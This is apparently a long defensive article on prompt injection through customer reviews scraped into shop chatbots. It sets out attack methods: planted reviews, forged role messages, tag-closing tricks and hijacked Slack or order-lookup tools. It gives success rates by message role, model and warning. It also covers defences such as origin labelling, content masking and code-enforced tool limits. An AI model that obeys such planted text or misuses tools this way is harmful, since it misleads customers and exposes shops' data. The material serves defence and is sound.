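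Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages and found that 66% of the pages with a copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then. This figure overstates how long injections usually last, because the search started from pages that still had one. When the researchers revisited injected instructions in ordinary page elements in January 2026, about a third were gone, although some sites may have shown the automated browser a different page.

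### What happens when a scraper discards the structure

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow these instructions. They took 100 different instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the page each one came from. Each model was given every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials.

| What the model received | Followed the instruction | Failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
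| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| A structured snapshot of the page as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The server's raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Three small models followed 8% of the instructions in plain text, the highest rate. Larger models followed between 2.4% and 3.4%. The low rates for HTML and raw responses are partly misleading because many of those pages were too long for the models to process. The snapshot is a fairer comparison because it rarely caused errors, and it still cut the rate by about 70%.

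Plugin scrapers produce text much like the plain text in this experiment, which had the worst results. A scraper that keeps only visible text drops most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, because about 70% were in places that a browser never displays, such as response headers, HTML comments and metadata. But removing the structure also makes the remaining injections more likely to work. The plain text in the experiment probably lacked some of the instructions for the same reason, so the rate among trials where the model could read the instruction may be higher than 3.9%.

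The result may not carry over to reviews. Khodayari and colleagues think structure helped because many instructions were in hidden parts of the page, and the HTML revealed this to the model. A shop's review form normally accepts only plain text, so a planted review would be visible. Structure could still help by showing that the text is inside a review, but the experiment didn't test this. Sellers who write their own listings may have more control over the formatting. A marketplace auditor should put white-on-white text in a test listing and see whether the scraper collects it, since removing the HTML also removes the styling that hid the text.

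### What a keyword search misses

The search looked for well-known phrases, so it was bound to find mostly one kind of instruction. About 99% of the instructions it found tell the model to drop its current task. Kaya and colleagues' least successful attacks opened that way. In planted text, blunt commands without such an opening were sometimes about four times as effective as the more elaborate wording of the main tests. The search is therefore best at finding attacks that models already resist, and it may miss plain commands. The low success rates in the 5,200 trials also come from this set of mostly familiar wording.

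Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. Their search misses disguised or newly worded instructions, most non-English text, instructions inside images, and pages that require a login. A site can also show an injection only to certain AI systems, hiding it from ordinary crawlers. Reviews that a script loads after the page opens are probably missing too, since Common Crawl mostly stores pages as the server sends them. The number may also have grown since October 2025. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

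The same kind of search takes seconds on a chatbot's knowledge base and is worth running, but somebody has to read the results. In Common Crawl, only 43% of the matches were real injections, and the rest included tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. A search with no matches also proves little, so a small shop would do better to read the reviews in its knowledge base, looking for false claims as well as commands. A review that says the shop now accepts returns for 90 days contains no instruction or suspicious phrase, but the chatbot may repeat it to the next customer as the shop's policy.

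## Separating a site's own text from third-party text

A plugin can screen text with an origin check, which works out who could have written a passage, or with a content filter, which judges whether the passage looks malicious. A false review about 90-day returns can get past any filter that searches for suspicious wording, but its position on the page still shows that a customer wrote it.

An origin check labels text by where it came from, so it doesn't need to recognise an attack. On a kettle's product page, it labels everything in the review section as customer text, whatever the content or language. Rewording a malicious review may get it past a filter that looks for attacks, but doesn't change its origin label. The drawback is that an accurate review, such as one reporting that the kettle works on induction, gets the same label as a malicious one.

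Papers differ on what counts as third-party text. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) treats text as untrusted if the site's owner cannot vouch for it, even if the owner put it there. By that standard, a product description that a shop imports from a supplier is third-party text unless somebody at the shop has checked it. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) uses a stricter rule, which counts text as user-generated if anyone except the site's operator can change what it displays. That includes a product's average star rating, although a number between one and five can't carry an instruction. The stricter rule is easier to apply consistently because nobody has to judge how dangerous each item is. A shop can then make exceptions for ratings, prices and dates.

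### False alarms from content filters

The pattern-based filters that Giovanny and colleagues tested flagged 35 to 50% of harmless sessions. At a shop with 1,000 chats a month, that would mean 350 to 500 false alarms, and the operator would soon turn the filter off. Filters that look for commands are also hard to use on product pages, because ordinary text such as a kettle's care instructions is mostly commands.

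That experiment used altered chat histories, so it doesn't show how well filters would work on planted reviews. Some specialised detectors are good at catching planted instructions. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) compared several detectors on four sets of attacks. DataSentinel missed at most 2.3% of the attacks in any set, while PromptGuard missed between 28% and 54%. But miss rates say little about a detector's quality without its false alarm rate, because a detector that flagged everything would miss nothing.

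Filters make more sense after an origin check, when they only have to examine customers' text. A false alarm then leaves one review out of the shop's knowledge base, rather than interrupting a customer's chat or removing a product description.

### How UGCBuster finds the reviews

Kaya and colleagues considered using taint analysis, which tracks outside input through a program's code, but doubted that plugin developers had the expertise. They built a simpler tool called UGCBuster (UGC stands for user-generated content). It looks for the HTML containers that hold customers' text, so it has to run before the scraper strips them out. On the kettle page, it would work like this:

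1. UGCBuster groups the text by its path, the chain of nested HTML elements that leads to it. The five reviews share one path, the reviewers' names share another, and the shop's description has its own.
2. A language model examines each group for signs of user writing, such as usernames, timestamps, comments, or threads of questions and answers.
3. The program moves up from the flagged paths to the highest container they share, so that the names, dates and review texts become one review section. It merges any sections that overlap.
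4. It gives each section a confidence score and lists it with the evidence and some sample text.
5. The plugin developer sets the scraper to skip the listed sections, which keeps the reviews out of the knowledge base.

The researchers tested UGCBuster on three pages from each of 10 real online shops, some with irregular or outdated HTML. It found the right containers every time, wrongly flagged only one section, and cost about $0.05 per page. The result is promising, but the test was small. A tool that failed completely at a quarter of all shops would still have about a 6% chance of handling 10 shops without a failure.

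A shop with 1,000 pages would pay about $50 to run UGCBuster on all of them once. Repeating this with every scrape would cost $2,600 a year for weekly scrapes and about $18,000 for daily ones. Few shops would need to, because product pages usually share a template. Running the tool on three pages from each of ten templates would cost about $1.50, and the scraper could apply the resulting lists to every page for free. Seip and colleagues likewise store a separate set of their own labelling rules for each type of page, and warn that merging the sets can let untrusted text through. The operator should run the tool again after a redesign, or if a listed section suddenly stops appearing.

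The conference reviewers' concern about determined attackers applies here, because the test didn't include any attempts to fool UGCBuster. The model that looks for reviews has to read them, so an attacker could post a review telling it that the section is the shop's official list of questions and answers. That claim would look odd among 40 ordinary reviews, but on a page with only one review the model has much less evidence against it. An operator who labels by template can reduce this risk by choosing pages with many old reviews.

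### Labelling a page with its text removed

To keep the labelling model from following planted instructions, Nikolić and colleagues remove the page's text before labelling and leave only a note of each passage's length. They also disguise link addresses and image names. The model still receives the page's nesting and the names its developer gave each part. These are often enough for labelling, since developers tend to give a review section a name like "review-list". The model then writes CSS selectors, short patterns that pick out particular HTML elements.

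The researchers compared their model's results with manual labels for three large sites. The model missed no types of untrusted element on Reddit, about 7% of them on Booking.com and just over 10% on GitLab, a site for software projects. Booking.com was difficult because many of its elements have meaningless names.

*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) labels a page from the outside in. Its model receives an element and the containers around it, but not the element's contents. If a heading or class name shows that users wrote what follows, everything inside is labeled as user-written, and nothing inside can regain a more trusted label. A reviewer can't gain trust by imitating one of the shop's headings, because the imitation is still inside the review section. The scheme also has a separate category for marketplace sellers, whose listings can look exactly like the site's own text.

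Seip and colleagues reverse the default by hiding the whole page and revealing only the parts that a rule identifies as the operator's. They compared this method with the automatic labels from Untrusted Content Masking on 115 web page captures they had labelled by hand.

| Method | Labelling model | Third-party free text missed | Site's own items hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show everything, then hide third-party text | Qwen3.8-27B | 44.1% | 5.2% |
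| Show everything, then hide third-party text | GPT-5.6-Luna | 36.7% | 4.7% |
| Hide everything, then reveal the site's own text | Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 76.9% |
| Hide everything, then reveal the site's own text | GPT-5.6-Luna | 0% | 56.3% |

The miss rates of 37 to 44% are far higher than those Nikolić and colleagues found for the same method, but the two tests measured different things. Nikolić and colleagues used a different model and counted kinds of element, so a kind that appeared 50 times on a page counted once. Seip and colleagues counted every visible item and applied their stricter definition. The miss rate for ordinary product reviews is probably lower than these figures, because reviews usually have a section to themselves. Even so, a shop shouldn't rely on automatic labels that nobody has checked.

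### Listing what to keep

Hiding more than half of a site's own content is a serious problem for an agent that has to use unfamiliar websites. Seip and colleagues' agent completed about 50% of one set of harmless tasks, compared with about 91% for an unprotected agent.

The same approach suits a shop much better because the operator knows its own pages. The operator can list by hand the few sections that the scraper should keep, such as the description, specifications and delivery terms, so no model is needed to identify them. Mistakes are also easier to spot than in a list of sections to remove. If the specifications are missing from the list of sections to keep, the chatbot can't answer questions about them, and a customer or the operator will notice. With a removal list that omits the customer questions, the chatbot repeats strangers' answers, possibly for months before anybody finds out.

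Some shops can avoid scraping. According to Kaya and colleagues, plugins also accept uploaded documents and plain text, so an operator can supply the product descriptions directly. WordPress stores comments in a separate database table from pages, so a plugin that runs on the site's server could read the pages from the database without the comments. Manual uploads go out of date, though, and a chatbot that quotes last year's price is a problem even if nobody attacks it.

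### Tracing text to a script

An outside company's script can also add text to a page after it loads, such as advertisements or reviews that the company collects for the shop. A browser normally treats anything a script writes into a page as the site's own. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, built a system that records which script created or changed each element, and ran it on the landing pages of 1,270 popular websites. The browser's standard attribution missed 58.7% of third-party elements, and 86% of the pages had at least one that it missed.

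Iqbal argues that site owners can't label all of this content because outside scripts add it while the page is running and may load further scripts. The problem is smaller for a shop with a list of sections to keep, because most added text appears outside those sections. A scraper that doesn't run scripts avoids nearly all of it but also misses product details that the shop loads by script.

But tracing scripts wouldn't solve the kettle shop's main problem. Iqbal's system trusts whatever the site's own server delivers, so a review stored in the shop's database and shown on its product page would count as the shop's own text. The system would catch reviews from an outside company's widget but miss those customers typed into the shop's form. A plugin would still have to examine the page's structure to find those.

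### Marking origin inside the model

After separating the texts, a plugin still has to pass the labels to the model. Zhang and colleagues propose changing the model so that every token carries a number for its origin: 0 for the operator's instructions, 1 for the model's own earlier text, 2 for the user's text and other trusted material, and 3 for untrusted material.

The numbers affect attention, the calculation by which a language model decides how much each token should draw on every other token. For tokens i and j, the changed model computes this score:

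`a_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d + B(r_i, r_j)`

The first part is the usual score, which compares q_i and k_j, two lists of numbers, each of length d, that the model derives from the tokens. The added term, B, depends only on the tokens' origins, r_i and r_j, and starts out strongly negative when one of the model's or the user's tokens attends to an untrusted one. Models turn these scores into weights with an exponential function, so a B of −5, for example, would cut an untrusted token's weight relative to the others to less than 1% of its usual value. Training then adjusts B and teaches the model what the origins mean.

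The changed models almost never followed planted instructions in four sets of tests. Without a defence, the main test model, LLaMA-3-8B, followed 17% to 33% of them.

This defence might be too strong for a shop that wants its chatbot to discuss reviews. In the training examples with an attack, only the planted instruction was labelled untrusted, while the document around it counted as trusted. The model therefore learned to ignore untrusted text and had little or no practice at taking facts from it. The chatbot might be unable to say what was in the reviews if the shop labelled them as untrusted, and labelling them as trusted would remove the protection.

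Shops can't use this method yet because it requires retraining the model, and website chatbots usually run on commercial models that the plugin can't change. The researchers tested it on four open models with at most 8 billion parameters. The application also has to supply the labels, so the plugin would still need to check where each piece of text came from before labeling it.

### Asking typed questions about hidden text

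Untrusted Content Masking lets a system use reviews without showing them to the main model. Nikolić and colleagues built it for agents that browse websites on a user's behalf. It replaces each third-party area of a page with a numbered placeholder, so the agent knows a review is there but can't read it. To learn about the review, the agent submits the placeholder's number, a question and the type of answer it wants: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or one option from a list. A separate model reads the hidden text to answer the question, and the software rejects any answer that doesn't fit the type.

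A planted instruction can still make the separate model give a wrong answer, but it can't reach the main agent, because an answer like "yes" or "4" is too short to contain it. This holds however the instruction is worded, which is the main advantage over a filter.

In tests of 100 tasks on 10 purpose-built websites, agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it. Masking made the cost per task 1.05 to 1.84 times as high, depending on the model and the type of task. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, apparently because the agent had less clutter to process.

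The researchers tested attacks by planting instructions on a copy of GitLab, with 12 different goals such as deleting a project. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an unprotected agent, 8% against an agent with a warning in its prompt, and 0% against an agent with masking. Twelve goals are too few to prove much, and masking's design is a stronger argument for it than this test.

The design depends on an honest site owner and correct labels. When the researchers deliberately left one untrusted element visible, 6% of the attacks on the agent succeeded, so a single mistake removed most of the advantage over a simple warning. Labelling GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand was manageable, taking 15 to 30 CSS selectors per site. A small shop has far fewer kinds of page and would probably need only a few.

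A shop's chatbot can meet both conditions more easily than a browsing agent can. The shop's operator chooses the chatbot, writes the pages and wants the labels to be right, whereas a browsing agent has to trust the owner of every site it visits. The hidden reviews and typed answers would work without changes. The shop could get the answers in advance, once for each new review, so customers wouldn't have to wait for a second model. The cost figures would not apply, because they come from agents that click through websites.

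Some questions, such as what exactly a reviewer disliked about the lid, need a free-text answer rather than a value of a fixed data type. Nikolić and colleagues let their separate model return free text if the user approves it first. A visitor to a shop's website can't judge whether a passage is safe to pass on, so the operator would have to approve the text beforehand.

### What to do with the reviews

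Excluding reviews makes the chatbot less useful because customers ask what reviewers think. A visitor might ask whether the kettle is noisy, which the shop's own description doesn't mention.

| Option | What the chatbot can answer | What a dishonest reviewer can still do | Work for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave reviews out | The description doesn't say, but the reviews on the product page may help | Nothing through the chatbot | List the sections to keep |
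| Summarise them into fixed fields | Of the 12 reviewers who mention noise, 9 call the kettle loud | Shift the count by one with each fake review | Choose the fields and process each review |
| Moderate them first | Reviewers complain of a whistle just before it boils | Plant anything that the moderator doesn't notice | Read every review |

Leaving reviews out is the best starting point for most small shops. A link to the reviews gives customers the full text, with the names, dates and star ratings that a chatbot's paraphrase often loses. The shop can still use facts from the reviews. If a customer reports that a kettle works on induction, the shop can test one and add the result to the product description. The chatbot can then give a better answer, because the shop vouches for the fact.

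Fixed fields suit shops with too many reviews for a customer to read. For kettles, the fields might be noise (quiet, loud or not mentioned), induction (works, doesn't work or not mentioned) and the main fault, chosen from a short list. A separate model fills in the fields for one review at a time, so an instruction in one review can't change the entries for another. Ordinary code then rejects any value that isn't one of the allowed options, counts the rest and passes only the totals to the main model.

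Processing 5,000 reviews should cost about 40 cents, at the same price per call as a system Iqbal measured that also examines a page piece by piece. That system made a median of 55 model calls per task, for less than half a cent in total.

Fixed fields stop planted instructions but not false reviews. In the noise example, three reviewers call the kettle quiet and nine call it loud, so a dishonest seller would need seven fake reviews to reverse the majority. Where only one reviewer has mentioned induction, two would be enough. The chatbot should therefore always give the number of reviewers on each side, and the shop could set a minimum, such as five reviewers, below which it doesn't report a total. Villa and Tan regard fake reviews as a problem for the platform's moderators that existed long before AI agents.

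A typed answer can also do harm if something important depends on it. Seip and colleagues point out that a single yes or no may be enough to make an agent do what an attacker wants. A wrong count of noisy kettles misleads a customer slightly, but a shop shouldn't let a field such as "confirmed defect" trigger a refund.

Moderation keeps the detail that fixed fields lose, and it takes only a few minutes for a shop that receives ten reviews a week. A moderator who knows the shop will spot the false claim about 90-day returns but probably won't know whether a kettle works on induction. Moderation also gets less reliable as the number of reviews grows. Seip and colleagues warn that people who must approve many requests in a row start to approve them without looking, and the same could easily happen to a moderator with hundreds of reviews to read. The moderator should reject instructions and false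 claims about the shop but keep honest complaints, because without them the chatbot will tell customers that every reviewer liked the product.

Approved reviews are still third-party text. The plugin should store them in separate chunks from the shop's descriptions, so that a search for the specifications doesn't also retrieve a review, and should label each review as written by a customer. The chatbot can then say that one reviewer used the kettle on an induction hob, without presenting this as the shop's advice. Kaya and colleagues also suggest stricter formatting for any customer text the plugin keeps, which makes planted instructions somewhat less effective.

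Whichever option the shop chooses, the operator should then delete the old knowledge base, build a new one, and repeat the "brindle teal" test on the private copy of the site.

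## Limiting what injected text can do: message roles and tool permissions

A moderator can miss a planted review, and a site redesign can break a scraper's settings, so a plugin developer should assume that some hostile text will reach the model. The harm depends partly on the message role the plugin gives to retrieved text, which affects how likely the model is to follow instructions in it. It also depends on what the chatbot's tools allow if the model does follow them.

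### Five ways to insert a passage

Plugins add the retrieved passage to the prompt in different ways, and Kaya and colleagues compared five.

| Where the passage goes | Messages in order | Plugins |
|---|---|---|
| Appended to the system prompt | system (instructions and passage), assistant (greeting), user (question) | P2, P10, P12 and probably P1 |
| Separate system message | system (instructions), assistant (greeting), user (question), system (passage) | Possibly P5, P11 and P13 |
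| Assistant message | system (instructions), assistant (greeting), user (question), assistant (passage) | P3, P4, P6 and P17 |
| User message | system (instructions), assistant (greeting), user (question), user (passage) | P7, P9 and P16 |
| Tool message | system (instructions), assistant (greeting), user (question), tool (passage) | P8 |

Of the 15 plugins that collect third-party content, seven give it the system role, and only P8 uses the tool role, which providers intend for outside text. The seven include the two most popular plugins. Their markers appeared on about 12,900 sites in April 2025, nearly three quarters of the total, compared with 557 for P8.

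Kaya and colleagues suggest that some developers append the passage to the system prompt to make sure the model uses it. This method is also the easiest to program, because a tool message normally has to answer a tool call, which means the plugin must also include a record of that call.

### How much the role mattered in 2025

The researchers tested the five methods in their simulated water bottle shop, whose knowledge base came from 35 product pages. They planted a review that named a product and included instructions for the chatbot to search the web for a competing brand and show the results. An innocent customer then asked about the product. The attack succeeded if the model ran that search and gave the customer links from the results.

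They tried this on 11 models, with 10 runs for each setting. They also varied the system prompt and whether the plugin put tags around the retrieved text to mark it as data. The table gives the average number of successes out of 10.

| Where the passage goes | Weakest prompt, no tags | Weakest prompt, tags | Hardened prompt, no tags | Hardened prompt, tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appended to the system prompt | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
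| Separate system message (OpenAI only) | 3.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Assistant message | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| User message | 3.1 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Tool message | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

With the weakest prompt and no tags, moving the passage from the system prompt to a tool message cut the average from 4.1 to 1.3. The operator gives up nothing by making this change, and the chatbot can still use the passage to answer questions.

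On the five OpenAI models in the study, a separate system message was less safe than appending, with 3.8 successes against 3.0. The tool message was still the safest, with 0.8. The figures for separate system messages cover only these five models, because the Claude and Gemini models accepted just one system message. The 3.8 is therefore not comparable with the overall figure of 4.1 for appending, which includes the Claude and Gemini models.

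The average for appended text also obscures large differences between models. When the plugin appended the review to the system prompt, the attack never succeeded against six models, but it succeeded five to ten times out of ten against each of the other five.

| Model | Appended to the system prompt | Tool message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9 | 1 |
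| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| The other six models | 0 | 0, except GPT-4.1-mini (4) |

Kaya and colleagues think the more advanced models were easier to hijack because they are better at following extra instructions in a system prompt. When the plugin appends a review to that prompt, the review becomes part of the message the model is trained to prioritize over all others.

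The split seems to follow the models' age more than their size. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both large models from 2024, scored 0, while o4-mini, a small model from 2025, scored 10. An operator whose plugin appends text could therefore have made the chatbot easier to attack by upgrading from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1.

Assistant messages are a poor choice, although they look almost as safe as tool messages in these averages. They present a stranger's review to the model as its own earlier output, and they did much worse on Gemini models once the plugin added tags.

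Hardening the system prompt usually helped a little, but it made GPT-4o more vulnerable when the plugin inserted text as a user message: the attack never worked with the weakest prompt but worked 9 times out of 10 with the hardened one. Even with a hardened prompt and the tool role, attacks succeeded in roughly 5 to 10% of runs.

Putting scraped content in a tool message also doesn't protect against false claims, such as the planted review about 90-day returns, because the model is supposed to use the facts in tool messages.

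### What delimiters add

Delimiters are markers, such as a pair of tags, that show the model where retrieved text begins and ends. On the OpenAI models with the weakest prompt, they cut attack success from 3.8 to 0.8 in separate system messages and from 2.8 to 0.8 in user messages, but only from 3.0 to 2.8 in text appended to the system prompt.

On the Gemini models, tags sometimes made injected text more effective. The average for assistant messages rose from 3.0 to 6.0. With the system prompt that banned coding, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the planted review in a tool message in two of 10 runs without tags and eight of 10 with them. Nobody has explained why, and 10 runs is a small sample, but a developer who adds tags should test them on each model the plugin offers.

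A reviewer can also type a closing tag to make the rest of the review appear to be outside the quoted text. Kaya and colleagues kept special characters out of their attacks, so their results don't show how well tags withstand this attack. The benchmark by McCauley and colleagues includes a similar trick, tested across 32 model configurations. Models resisted 75.4% of instructions that attackers simply added to a tool's output, but 69.6% when the attack also imitated a boundary. Resistance fell to 64.0% when that attack also included a request to pause the current task.

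The usual defence is to escape the text, replacing characters such as angle brackets with harmless codes so that nobody can type a working tag. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) tested this defence against attacks that imitate role markers, using prompts built with Handlebars, a common tool for filling in templates. Escaping reduced the attacks' success rate from 68% to 54% on GPT-4o mini, but only from 96% to 94% on GPT-4.1 mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every attack with or without escaping. Escaping is easy and worth doing, but it won't stop most of these attacks on a model that is prone to following injected text.

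### How well newer models keep to the hierarchy

All the models in the 2025 experiment now have successors, and providers have kept training models to follow the instruction hierarchy. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini against a second model that kept generating new attacks. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model's answers, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The trained model's ordinary chat quality fell slightly.

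Training like this protects only text with the right label, so it doesn't help a plugin that puts reviews in the system prompt.

In the most detailed recent measurements, McCauley and colleagues found that models were worse at resisting instructions in tool output (69.6% on average) than at following the system prompt when a user tried to override it (84.6%). Commercial models averaged 79.3% on tool output and open-weight models 55.5%. The test included a simulated retail assistant that encountered the hostile instruction in a product description, much as a shop's chatbot would.

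The researchers also varied the warning in the system prompt. The table shows the share of injected instructions that some of the models resisted.

| Model | No warning | Short warning that tool output is untrusted | Detailed warning about prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning) | 93.7% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| GLM 5 | 61.4% | 70.9% | 83.4% |
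| Grok 4.20 (with reasoning) | 31.0% | 63.7% | 88.9% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 31.6% | 31.1% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 5.4% | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| Average of all 32 | 63.4% | 69.3% | 76.2% |

Grok 4.20 and Nova 2 Lite started out almost equal, but the detailed warning nearly solved the problem for one and barely affected the other. A plugin's standard template should include such a warning because it takes almost no effort to add, but an operator can't assume it will work on the chosen model.

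Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score shows only that it resisted this benchmark's fixed attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In OpenAI's own tests of the GPT-5.6 models in August 2026, hostile instructions in outside content succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Attacks sent directly by a user succeeded against the Sol version only about 0.05% of the time.

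Other tests produced much higher rates. *INFUSE* (2026) found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average, and that newer models weren't reliably safer. GPT-5 failed more often (26.3%) than the smaller GPT-5-Nano (8.4%), often because it treated instructions in files as required steps in the task. Rates from different tests aren't comparable because each test used different attacks and tasks.

Even a 3% success rate is a problem for a popular product, because every customer question about the product could trigger the attack in the planted review. If attempts were independent, the attack would have a 78% chance of working at least once in 50 conversations. In practice, they aren't independent, because the same text tends to work on a given model nearly always or hardly ever, so an attacker who can vary the text does better. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical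 interface, without extra safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

### Whether the ranking of methods still holds

None of these tests repeats the five-way comparison. The closest is *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026), which attacked OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, through several channels. OpenClaw gives group chat messages the user role and emails a tool role. With all five models tested, every group chat attack succeeded, compared with 2 to 20% of email attacks. The attacks' wording also differed between the two channels, and there were only 15 group chat attacks per model, so the role may not explain the whole gap. But the result fits the 2025 finding that outside text is much riskier in the user role than in the tool role.

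With a commercial model, the tool role is probably still the safest choice and the system role the worst. The order of the other methods is uncertain, and with open-weight models even the best and worst choices are in doubt. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), only some of eight models gave system messages priority over user messages. Others gave user messages priority, or behaved the same whichever role carried the instruction.

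The tool label can also fail if the text sounds like a customer wrote it. Ye and colleagues put text written in a user's style into tool messages. Measured from the models' internal activity, the probability that this text was tool output was only 9 to 20%. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with how strongly the model mistook the text for a user's, from 2% at the lowest level to 70% at the highest.

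Ranking sources more finely is unlikely to help, for example by telling the model to trust the shop's descriptions more than approved reviews, and approved reviews more than unread ones. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* tested 13 models on conflicts among many levels of authority, and the best model resolved only 42.7% correctly. Keeping unread reviews out of the knowledge base is more reliable.

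An auditor can test a plugin and model on the private copy of the site by posting a review that contains an instruction to end answers with an unusual word, then asking the chatbot about the product 20 times. A chatbot that fails this test won't necessarily misuse a tool if a review instructs it to, because models are better at resisting dangerous instructions. McCauley and colleagues found that models resisted 49.8% of injected instructions about the format of an answer, but 77.7% of those calling for an unauthorised action.

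### What happened when the chatbot had a tool

Hostile text can change only what a chatbot says, unless the chatbot has tools, in which case the text can also make it take actions. By April 2025, six of the 17 plugins supported tools, and Kaya and colleagues had found 144 live P1 chatbots that used them. Leaked details suggested that some sites' own tools could query databases, write emails or help recover passwords.

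The researchers tested a ready-made tool from P1 that sends a message to a company's Slack, a workplace chat service, when a visitor mentions certain topics. The tool's instructions told the chatbot to post in one channel and mention only topics from a list. The attacker tried to make it post a malicious link in a channel that the whole company reads. An employee might well click the link because it would come from the company's own chatbot.

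The researchers sent this direct attack either as an ordinary user message or as a forged message under another role. The table gives the average number of successes out of 10.

| Models | System prompt | Forged system message | Forged assistant message | User message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weakest | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| OpenAI | Hardened, with coding ban | 6.0 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Anthropic | Weakest | Not possible | 7.3 | 3.3 |
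| Anthropic | Hardened, with coding ban | Not possible | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemini | Weakest | Not possible | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Gemini | Hardened, with coding ban | Not possible | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Forged messages worked more often when the system prompt was hardened. The hardened prompts told the chatbot to refuse tasks outside its role, such as writing code, but sending notifications was part of its role. The prompts didn't restrict which channel it sent them to.

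Protecting the conversation history would have helped a lot with the OpenAI models but not at all with the Gemini models, which sent the malicious link every time a visitor simply typed the request. Anthropic's models were the hardest to trick into revealing their prompts or writing code, but they did worse here than OpenAI's. An operator who chose a model because it resists one kind of attack could be badly exposed to another.

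Kaya and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the tool instructions. It added a general rule to ignore any request to call the tool or change its settings, and a specific rule to use only the listed channel and topics. The new instructions reduced successful attacks by 40 to 75%. At that rate, an attacker who could hijack a tool 7 times out of 10 would still succeed about 2 to 4 times. The attackers in this test also hadn't adapted to the new wording. Leong found that the prompt-based defences in his tests worked on some models and not others, and that attackers could get around them by rephrasing.

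### Taking the decision away from the model

A plugin can prevent the Slack attack with two small changes to the tool. The operator, not the model, chooses the channel in the settings. The model only picks a topic from a fixed list, and ordinary code writes the message. The tool then can't post a link or use another channel, even if an attacker manipulates the model. A visitor could still trigger too many notifications, which a limit of a few per chat would stop.

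Fixed recipients are just as useful for email. In tests of AI agents doing legal work, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that injected text could make GPT-5.2 send confidential messages to the wrong person in up to 88.2% of attempts. A shop's chatbot that forwards complaints needs only one address, which should be fixed in the settings.

Some tools need more flexibility, so the code has to check each call before running it. Zhao and colleagues put a program between the OpenClaw agent and its tools that allowed each call, blocked it or asked a person. Together with a filter on incoming text, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against the agent with GPT-5.3-Codex from 27.2% to zero. In ordinary work it interrupted only 9 of 899 calls, which is encouraging. The drop to zero is less impressive than it looks because the researchers wrote some of the rules with these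 attacks in mind.

The checks have to examine what a call will do. Leong's file-deletion program stopped all 83 attempts to delete files outside the permitted folder. In 34 of them, the path looked acceptable but led to a link pointing outside the folder, so checking only the text of the path would have let them through.

### The kettle shop's order lookup

Suppose the shop adds an order-tracking tool. In a careless version, the model reads an order number from the chat, passes it to the tool and gets back the full order, including the buyer's name and address. The system prompt instructs the model to discuss only the visitor's own orders. But the model can't verify the visitor's identity, and order numbers often run in sequence, so a stranger could try neighbouring numbers.

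In a safer version, the model supplies the order number and the server supplies the customer's identity from the login session. The database query requires both:

`SELECT status, delivery_date FROM orders WHERE order_id = ? AND customer_id = ?`

The first question mark stands for the order number from the model, and the second for the logged-in customer. If the order belongs to somebody else, the query returns nothing. The server must never accept the customer's identity from the chat or the model. It should also give the same answer for a missing order as for someone else's, so that a stranger can't find out which order numbers exist.

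The query returns only the two fields the chatbot needs. Returning the address and telling the model to keep it secret would be a mistake, even if the model obeyed. Kaya and colleagues inspected P1's traffic and found that its tools' raw output reached the browser before the model processed it, so anyone could have read a field the model left out of its answer.

Many customers buy without an account. The shop can email a one-time code to the address on the order and have the visitor enter it in a separate form. The server checks the code and unlocks that order for the rest of the chat, without involving the model.

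Tools that change something need stricter limits.

| Action | Limit in code | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Only the logged-in customer's orders, and 10 lookups per chat | Make the chatbot look up the customer's own order without being asked |
| Cancel an order | The customer presses a button that shows the order number and the item | Persuade the customer to press it |
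| Give a refund | At most $20 per order and $100 per day, with staff approving anything larger | Obtain small refunds until the daily cap |
| Search the web | Switched off | Nothing through this tool |

Code should write the text on the confirmation button from the actual details of the tool call. If the model writes it, the button could show a harmless action because of hostile text while the tool cancels an order.

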